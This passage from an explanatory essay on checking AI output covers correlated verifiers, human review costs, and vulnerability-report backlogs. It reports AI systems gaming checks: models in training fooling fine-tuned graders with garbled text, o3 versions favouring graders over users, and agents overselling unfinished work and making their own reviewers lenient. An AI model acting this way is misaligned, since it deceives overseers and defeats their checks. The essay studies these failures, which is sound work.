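A second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. For the model that is right 1% of the time, suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first. If the two make their mistakes independently, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 15% to 77%. If half of the wrong answers that fool the first check also fool the second, the share rises only to 25%. Similarly, a hundred more tests with whole numbers would not have caught the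 program that rounded decimals. A good second check is therefore of a different kind, such as limits on what a patch may change, or a tool that looks for inconsistent data types without running the program.

### When the specification is wrong

A checker can also apply its specification perfectly and still pass wrong output when the specification doesn't match what the user meant. Suppose someone asks a model for every number x for which x² = 2x, and it answers 2. A program substitutes 2 into the equation, finds that both sides equal 4, and accepts the answer. But 0 is also a solution, and the program checked only that each proposed number was a solution, not that none were missing.

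Yin reports this kind of failure on a harder problem, where the right answer was 0 and 2 and the model gave only 2. Checking more numbers doesn't reliably fix this. In a run of 20 problems, the program tested a sample of values and accepted three wrong answers, each time because the sample had missed the important value. It worked better to have a program solve the equation and compare its complete set of solutions with the model's. But that only works where a program can solve the problem, and a user who has such a program may not need the model.

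Yin's main system had a subtler fault. A language model split each mathematics problem into parts and solved them, and a program checked the parts. The program had passed all 42 of its own tests. But the model chose the parts, so the program sometimes confirmed a correct answer to a part that did not match the original problem. It could also miss errors the model made when combining the parts. A separate check of the final answer caught one such error, a range of −1 to 1 that should have been 0 to 1.

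The complete system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model working alone solved all 20 every time. Splitting up the problems introduced mistakes that the checks missed. These results suggest that a checker's score on its own tests can be a poor predictor of how the whole system will perform. They are weaker evidence that checking usually does harm, because Yin tested one family of models on problems that were already easy for it.

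Proof checkers have the same weakness when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. If the statement mistakenly assumes that some number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of anything about that number. Yin gives the example of Safe, a system that uses Lean to check each step of a model's reasoning. Lean confirms the proofs, but a language model writes the statements, and nothing in the system confirms that they cover every case. A person can compare the statement with the original problem, as the auditors of the invariant subspace proof did, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

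A checker with sound rules can still pass wrong output if it receives false facts. Yin cites an authorisation system for AI agents that allows an action only if the platform's records contain a user's confirmation. In its evaluation, the system blocked every unauthorised action when the records were genuine, but 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmations were forged.

Yin therefore suggests judging a check by where its specification comes from and what acceptance guarantees. The specification should come from something whose errors are unrelated to the model's, such as a measurement or the result of running a program. A checker should also be able to withhold a verdict. In a study of invented medical cases, Yin used the Alvarado score, an established points system for suspected appendicitis. When facts were missing, a program calculated the lowest and highest scores the patient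 could have. One case could have scored anywhere from 3 to 8, so the program did not confirm the model's confident diagnosis. Another would have scored at least 7 whatever the missing blood test showed, which was enough to count as high risk.

### Training a model to pass

The value of f depends on which wrong answers the model writes as well as on the checker, so training against the checker can change it, although the acceptance formula treats it as fixed. If training made every passing answer more likely in the same proportion, right and wrong answers to each question would end up in the ratio pt to (1 − p)f, the same as with unlimited retries. Training can also produce a worse ratio, because a trick that fools the checker may earn rewards on thousands of questions, while a right answer earns a reward on only one.

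*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in mathematics. It first tested ordinary programs that compare a model's answer with the answer key. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average. For example, such a program may reject "3 hours" if the key has "180 minutes". The programs rejected more right answers from stronger models, partly because stronger models solved problems with more complicated answers.

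Huang and colleagues then had a small language model review the answers that the program had rejected, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with different versions of this combined checker. With the program alone, Qwen averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests. Adding an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model as the reviewer raised the average to 57.3%. They also fine-tuned the DeepSeek model for checking, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but Qwen averaged only 55.6% when trained with this version.

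This happened because models in training had found ways to fool some of the fine-tuned checkers. The researchers detected it by having GPT-4o mark the same answers separately, and its marks did not match the checker's rewards. In further tests, empty characters or garbled text could fool every checker that wrote out its reasoning. Checkers that gave only a verdict were much harder to fool, and one training run with such a checker showed no sign of exploitation.

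A model might also learn a general habit of working out what any grader wants and supplying it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Because the study covered a single run and the researchers created the conflict themselves, it doesn't establish how often models in ordinary use put a grader first.

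*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during this sort of training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If that is right, training on a greater variety of checked tasks would not solve the problem by itself. It would make tricks that work on only one checker less useful, but it would also favour a general habit of pleasing graders.

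Hidden checks help here if they stay out of training. If the reward keeps rising and the score on a hidden check doesn't, the model is probably learning to satisfy the grader rather than do the work. Huang's team made this comparison using separate marks from GPT-4o. But a hidden check becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes it, because they are then optimising for that check too.

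### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A checker that tests only the final answer will reward a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had experts examine models' answers to 2,500 questions in science, mathematics and engineering. In 17% of the responses, the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. This doesn't harm a user who needs only the final answer. In training, though, the reward also reinforces the bad reasoning, which may lead to a wrong answer on the next question.

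Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded a model only when a checker approved both the answer and the reasoning. Qwen3-14B scored 7 to 9 percentage points higher on three sets of competition problems when trained this way than when rewarded for right answers alone. Only the final answers were scored, so better-looking reasoning alone can't explain this large gain.

They also found that the more accurate a checker was on their examples, the more a model improved when trained with it. Huang's team had found that a checker's accuracy on fixed examples was a poor guide to how well it would work in training. The two results may be compatible, because Huang's examples tested whether a checker could match a final answer to the key, while Wang's tested whether it could find a flaw in an argument. A checker that reads the argument may be harder to fool with garbled text.

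Checking the reasoning is also harder than checking the answer. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended thinking, judged final answers correctly 90% of the time on Wang's examples, but its accuracy fell to 79% when it had to judge the reasoning too. The best checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 89%. Wang's team kept only solutions that another checking model judged inconsistently, so these rates are for difficult cases.

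## Can language models check language models?

Wang's team used language models to judge reasoning because no ordinary program can follow an argument written in English. Most hard-to-check work likewise has to be checked by either another model or a person. The first careful experiments suggested that models would be poor at checking.

### When GPT-4 checked itself

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problems, with 100 of each. After each answer, they asked GPT-4 in a separate query whether the answer was right. If GPT-4 rejected it, the system sent back the criticism with all the earlier attempts, and this continued until GPT-4 approved an answer or reached 15 rounds. They then ran the same loop with a sound checker, instead of GPT-4, judging the answers.

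In graph colouring, the model had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. In the 24 puzzle, it had to combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The other two tasks were Blocksworld and a version of it with the names disguised.

| Task | Solved with no check | Solved with GPT-4 checking | Solved with a sound checker | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
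|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 96% | 7% |
| 24 puzzle | 5% | 3% | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15% | 19% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97% | 1% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 often found a correct answer, rejected it and went on to a wrong one. It accepted about 4% of correct colourings and 7% of wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, weak evidence that a colouring was wrong. Its criticisms mentioned links that didn't exist.

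Rejected correct answers explain less of the drop on the 24 puzzle, where GPT-4 rejected only a fifth of them. The number of puzzles solved fell from five to three, which could easily be chance. Even so, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equaled 24 and then marked it wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a similar problem on easier questions. They asked models to review their own answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in those questions often looked relevant, and the request for a review seemed to push the model into switching answers. The size of the drop depended on how the request was worded.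 One plain request to verify the answer lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the word problems by only half a point.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers and its score could not fall. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. The result is little evidence of the model's judgement because, as Stechly and colleagues point out, anyone who is told when an answer is wrong can solve a multiple-choice question by not repeating a rejected option.

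Debate between copies of a model helped, but less than a simple vote. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, accuracy on the word problems rose from 76.7% to 83.0%. The debate took nine responses, and taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%.

Kambhampati and colleagues had a reason to expect such results. A program can check a colouring by looking once at each link, whereas finding a colouring may take a long search. But checking is easier only for a system that carries out these steps. If a language model retrieves text resembling what it saw in training, it may be no better at checking than at solving. The Blocksworld results fit this explanation well. Changing the names left every step of the check the same, yet GPT-4 went from rejecting 15% of correct plans to rejecting 97%.

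Kambhampati and colleagues qualified their objection, allowing that a model's criticism might be useful if its training included "corrections data" as well as correct answers. Developers have since trained models on roughly that kind of data.

### Models trained to check

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open models and found that a range of the models recovered, including some with no special training in long reasoning. A planted error may be easier for a model to catch than one of its own, though, because the model might not have made that error itself.

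DeepSeek went much further with mathematical proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They built a grader that reads a proof in ordinary mathematical language, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, without seeing a model solution:

1. A model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of them.
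2. The grader practised on these proofs. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.
3. This reward had a loophole. A grader that gave a bad proof the right score could earn full marks even if the flaws it listed were imaginary. The team therefore trained a second grader, the "meta-verifier", to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score.
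4. The first grader's reward became the product of the two marks, so that inventing flaws no longer paid.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. The meta-verifier rated the reports, so these ratings are weaker evidence than a mathematician's would be.

The team then used the grader to train a proof writer. They noticed that when the writer produced a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. So they also rewarded honest self-assessment. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%, so the writer earned a higher reward by admitting a mistake than by hiding it.

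For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write better proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Repeating a check can catch flaws that a single check would probably miss. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. But repetition doesn't help if the model can't detect that kind of flaw at all.

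Human experts graded the final proofs and found that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. The experts' marks matter because a writer trained against a grader may only have learned to fool it, as happened with some of the trained checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. In this case, the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the system had usually found the real flaws in its own proofs.

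GPT-4's failures therefore no longer show the limits of what models can do, but they are still a reason for caution about asking a model to check a kind of work it has had little training in checking.

### Combining weak checkers

Someone without a specially trained grader can combine many ordinary ones. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built a system called Weaver from 33 open models. Some were general chatbots acting as judges, and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Weaver chose one answer per question.

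| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama's first answer | 68.4% |
| Llama checking its own answers | 68.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect checker | 91.9% |

(The paper prints 66.9% in the second row, but the four scores behind it average 68.2%.)

Weaver gives the better checkers more weight, which made it between 2 and 10 percentage points more accurate than a plain average of the same checkers. It has to work out which checkers are better without knowing the right answers, and it does this from how often they agree. Suppose that two checkers are each right with probability a, and that they make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

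agreement rate = a² + (1 − a)²

If two checkers are each right with probability a and make errors independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 68% of answers and do better than chance, a must be 0.8. Weaver solves a larger set of such equations for all its checkers, using correct answers to 1% of the questions.

The method assumes that checkers make mistakes independently. Two checkers that were right 80% of the time but always made the same mistakes would agree on every answer, and the equation would put their accuracy at 100%. Weaver worked well anyway, but its gains shrank as the researchers added more checkers, which they attributed partly to shared biases on hard questions. They also tried grouping questions by how often Llama got them right. This requires an answer key, so Weaver might do somewhat worse in ordinary use.

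Running 33 checkers on 100 answers takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained a single small model, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by 99.97%.

### Where checking is easier for a model

Researchers call a model's advantage at checking the "generation-verification gap", but they measure it in incompatible ways. Saad-Falcon's gap is how far a real checker falls short of a perfect one, so a smaller gap is better. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the accuracy a model gains by keeping only the answers of its own that it approves, so a larger gap is better.

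Song and colleagues found that this gain depends heavily on the task. On trivia questions it was less than one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model they tested, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved only 9% at first, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, although checking a sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in. They suspect that the pretraining data contained plenty of mathematics marked right or wrong but little sudoku marked that way, which is close to Kambhampati's point about corrections data.

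Models also checked each other's work. Stronger checkers helped more, but any given checker helped less when the model being checked was stronger, because the mistakes that remained were harder to spot. These models date from 2024 and earlier, so the pattern is more useful now than the numbers.

Facts are more complicated than the trivia result suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could supply it. After further training on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to supply the answer but could recognise it for longer.

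GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 followed the same pattern on real data from 2002 to 2024. The researchers asked them about closing prices for the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which the web covers in decreasing detail. The models could neither state nor recognise facts with very little coverage and could do both for facts with plenty, so they were better at checking than answering only for facts with moderate coverage.

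The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of checking. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could judge an answer that someone else proposed, while Song and colleagues tested whether it could tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. The second task is probably harder on trivia, since a model's wrong answer is one it already rated as likely.

Models fail in a different way when a fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer, the models stopped giving the old one but often still accepted it alongside the new one. New information seldom comes with a statement that the old version is now false. A model reviewing a tax guide from memory might therefore accept last year's threshold as readily as this year's.

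### Why a second model may not be a second opinion

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss different errors at random, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same ones, both will miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share m, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + φm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors (m = 0.1) and their misses have a correlation of φ = 0.4, both miss the same 4.6% of errors. The second reviewer then catches a little over half of what the first missed, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if their misses were independent.

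*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for other similarities, two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes 2 to 7 percentage points more often, so switching to another company's model removes only a little of the overlap.

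More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer keys may explain some of this, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole trend. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a different measure, which also accounts for the probability each model assigned to each option.

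When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, models weaker than that one scored too high, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. The scores were too low for stronger models, which lost marks wherever they were right and the key was wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the link between similarity and marks was weaker but held for every judge, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

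Newer studies found that adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their majority verdict with that of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

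effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72% of questions. If each judge had kept the same error rate but their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such question. The best single judge did as well as the panel, scoring 71.8%, and clearly beat it on two other sets of questions. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most people's answers, and people disagreed with each other about many of these sentences. But Kohli also found that the panel was worth about two independent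 votes on a test where judges chose the better of two responses, and the panel was right far more often on that test.

The results for law are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which models were right.

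These results seem to conflict with Weaver's success. One difference is that Weaver's checkers varied greatly in quality, so finding the good ones could help, while Kohli's judges were all about equally accurate. Even when Kohli gave the weighting methods the right answers, they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

### AI reviewers on long projects

In real work, the author can influence the reviewer, an important effect that multiple-choice questions leave out. The Redwood Research post on overselling describes this from one researcher's experience, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled study. Newer models may also do better.

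The researcher found that a separate copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if it was told to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions. On harder projects, write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that the author had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer's instructions named the exact kind of cheating. Reviewers also often accepted excuses, such as claims that a missing part was "future work" or that time had run out when there was no time limit.

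Reviewers were much more likely to catch cheating when they were told to look for it and what kind to look for. When the model under review launched its own reviewers, its instructions sometimes made them more lenient. The researcher also found that reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better.

If this experience is typical, choosing the attempt with the best review could favour cheating. A second reviewer wouldn't fix that if it read the same misleading write-up.

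### What makes a model checker useful

A language model is most useful as a checker when it can use tools, is independent of the author, and has a narrow question to answer.

Tools help because they replace the steps that models get wrong. GPT-4 misjudged graph colourings partly because it included links that didn't exist, a mistake that a short program checking the real links can't make. Replacing GPT-4's verdict with such a program raised the share of graphs solved from 2% to 37%. This is only indirect evidence about a model that decides for itself when to run a program, because it could run the wrong one or misread the result. But a reviewer that can look up this year's tax threshold at least doesn't have to rely on its memory, which may contain both the current figure and an older one.

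Adding a second model isn't enough to make a check independent. Yin calls another language model's answer external but not independent, and the measured correlations mostly support this. Some useful precautions take almost no effort, such as hiding the author's write-up from the reviewer and having someone other than the author write the reviewer's instructions. Anyone who relies on two reviewers can also plant 100 known errors and count how many each misses and how many both miss. If each misses ten and both miss the same nine, the second reviewer isn't worth using because it caught only one error that the first missed.

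But a checker doesn't always need to be completely independent of the model it checks. In DeepSeek's final runs, one model both wrote and checked the proofs, and human experts confirmed most of the results. The model had been trained to find flaws, and it checked each proof many times in fresh runs. Repeated checking works for flaws that the model detects at least occasionally.

Language models check work better when the question is narrow. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported flaw was easier for a model than finding one, and took fewer examples to learn. This let the researchers replace human scoring altogether in their last two rounds of training. Several runs of the grader looked for flaws, other runs voted on whether each reported flaw was real, and the system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. The Redwood researcher's reviewers likewise did better when they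 knew what kind of cheating to look for.

The drawback is that someone has to think of the question first. A reviewer that checks only whether the museums in an itinerary are open won't report that the traveller has only 20 minutes to change planes. An open-ended review is worth adding to look for problems that nobody has listed, but if it finds none, that is much weaker evidence that the work is sound.

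## What can human review catch, and what does it cost?

A person can notice problems that nobody listed in advance, as Mollick did with the dull literature course. But if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, there is little point in using a model.

### When review saves time

Suppose that a job takes a person H minutes by hand, that reviewing a model's attempt takes R minutes, and that the model is right with probability p. Suppose too that the reviewer catches every error and then does the job by hand. Every attempt costs R minutes, and a share 1 − p of them cost another H minutes. The model therefore saves time only if

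R + (1 − p)H < H, or more simply R < pH

For a job that takes a person 60 minutes, using a model saves time on average if review takes less than 54 minutes when the model is right 90% of the time, or less than 18 minutes when it is right 30% of the time. A 20-minute review would save an average of 34 minutes in the first case and waste 2 in the second. Review can take longer if the reviewer can repair a bad attempt instead of starting again. If a repair takes 15 minutes, a model that is right 30% of the time saves time as long as review takes less than 49.5 minutes.

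On some tasks R is close to H, so even a very good model saves little. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of finding one number in a particular table in each of a million PDFs. To check an answer, someone has to open the file and find the same table. The model could shorten this by giving the page and row along with the number. The essay's other example is translation, where it claims that checking a passage means translating it. That seems too strong, because a bilingual reader can spot a missing sentence without writing a translation.

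Missed errors change the calculation. Let m be the share of errors that the reviewer misses, and L the eventual cost of each one, converted into minutes of work. The model is then worth using only if

R < pH − (1 − p)m(L − H)

For the 60-minute job, these are the longest reviews that would still be worthwhile:

| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches every error | 54 minutes | 18 minutes |
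| Reviewer misses a fifth, and each costs 10 hours | 43 minutes | Never worthwhile |
| Reviewer misses a fifth, and each costs 40 hours | 7 minutes | Never worthwhile |

People also make mistakes when they work by hand. If they make a 10-hour mistake in 2% of jobs, the 43-minute limit rises back to about 54 minutes, because reviewed work from the 90% model has the same error rate.

How much harm errors do helps explain which AI products people find useful. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that tools for writing research reports had been more useful than agents that shop online. A bad report does little harm if someone reads it before acting on it, but a bad purchase costs money straight away.

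### How well people review

People can misjudge how much time a model saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to today's tools. But people may well still misjudge the time saved, which is a good reason to time some reviews instead of guessing R.

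People also miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the suggestions contained planted errors. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong brand made the same kind of mistake. Zhou and colleagues (2024) also found that people supervising models often overlooked wrong answers that sounded sensible.

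Reviewers reject good work too. In METR's blind review, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. If a company measures its model by how often reviewers approve the output, the result therefore depends partly on the reviewers.

Many users already see checking as a burden. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 volunteers in 159 countries, all Claude users, during one week of December 2025. Unreliability was their most common worry, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. The unreliability category included invented facts and fake citations as well as a "verification burden defeating the purpose", so we can't tell how many people were worried about checking in particular. One employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince an AI it was wrong. Since 81% of respondents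 said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it, the complaints came mostly from people who also found it useful.

Review may also explain why faster work doesn't always lead to more finished products. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 programmers, in which coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. This pattern would appear if code were waiting for review, but also if programmers were using agents for small changes that don't need a release.

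### Good on average, unpredictable on the next task

The time-saving rule needs p for the task at hand, which people seldom know. Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (January 2026) works out what follows from this, using four main assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, and tasks close together tend to have similar answers. The expected squared difference between two answers grows in proportion to the distance between them.
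- The AI knows the right answers at points scattered randomly along the line. It estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known point to the next.
- An answer is worth less to the user the larger its expected error. Beyond some tolerance, the user would do better without the AI. The tolerance is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check.
- The user knows how good the AI is on average, but not where the known points are.

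For a task at distance d from the start of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. It is zero at either end and largest in the middle, where it reaches X/4.

Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. If the bridge alternates between safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing it spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet an AI's long gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. When the known points are scattered randomly, the typical task falls in a gap twice as long as average.

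Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge is safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans, and the walker still can't see which they are. Similarly, a user who can't tell where an AI is likely to fail has to rely on it for everything or nothing. Until the average error falls below the user's tolerance, the sensible choice is not to rely on it at all, so a lower average error brings no benefit.

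Users would do much better if they could see the AI's expected error on each task. When the average error exactly equals the tolerance, Gans's formulas imply that users with this information would rely on the AI for about 62% of tasks and gain about a third of what perfect answers to every task would be worth. Without it, they would gain nothing on average.

In the model, people can get this information by checking. Checking is worth most when the AI is almost good enough to use unchecked. If the AI is much worse than that, people can avoid it, and if it is much better, there are few bad answers to find. Even when checking is most valuable, it is worthwhile only if it costs less than about a third of the value of a perfect answer.

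People can also learn from experience where the AI works, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks are varied and open-ended. What they learn can also go out of date, because someone who has learned to avoid a kind of task won't discover that a new version of the AI can do it.

These results depend on the known points being random, but developers can target weak spots instead. In Gans's model, adding a known point in the middle of an 8-metre gap reduces the average error 16 times as much as adding one in the middle of a 2-metre gap. An AI improved this way would become more accurate and more even, and so easier to use without checking.

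### Software flaws waiting for a person

When a model produces work faster than people can judge it, review becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for security flaws, and outside firms check many of the findings before the people who maintain the software receive them. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026 on a public dashboard:

| Stage | Findings |
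|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only about one finding in six. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and it sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans that Anthropic offers to projects that sign up. The projects' maintainers sort through the findings themselves, so they take over much of the review from Anthropic's contractors.

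Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, which lists far fewer fixes than the dashboard. It marks 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The ledger omits details of a flaw until a disclosure period ends, which might explain the difference. The two counts also differed in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

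Whether repairs seem to have stalled depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the ledger and counted only 15 more fixes in two months, while the models added 11,813 findings. On the dashboard, fixes rose by 208 over the same period. But the backlog grew by either measure. In May, according to dashboard figures quoted by Openwall (2026), maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws, leaving 1,499 unpatched. The number of reported flaws without a patch has since nearly tripled to 4,458.

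Review is only one cause of that backlog, since someone also has to write, test and release each patch. The figures also leave out some successful repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Anthropic's model to find flaws in their own software and fix them without the fixes appearing in the ledger.

If a share p of reports describe real flaws, a maintainer has to read an average of 1/p reports to find one. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which would mean just over one report per flaw. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. That is about four assessed reports for each confirmed flaw.

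Curl is only one project, and the two groups were also judging different things. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. A security firm can confirm that a bug exists, while a maintainer also decides whether it matters. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical in severity, but maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings.

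Better automatic sorting would have saved people some of this work by catching duplicates. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 entries in its ledger as duplicates of its other findings, many of which it had already reported to maintainers.

### Reviewing less as trust grows

A pilot program in Utah reduces physician review in stages. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

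The physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it only in the first stage. In the later stages, the physician can correct mistakes and learn how common they are, but some patients will already have used the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be much harder to defend for drugs that can do serious harm within days.

The early stages can rule out common errors but not rare ones. If a share e of prescriptions are wrong, the chance of seeing no errors among n patients is

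(1 − e)^n

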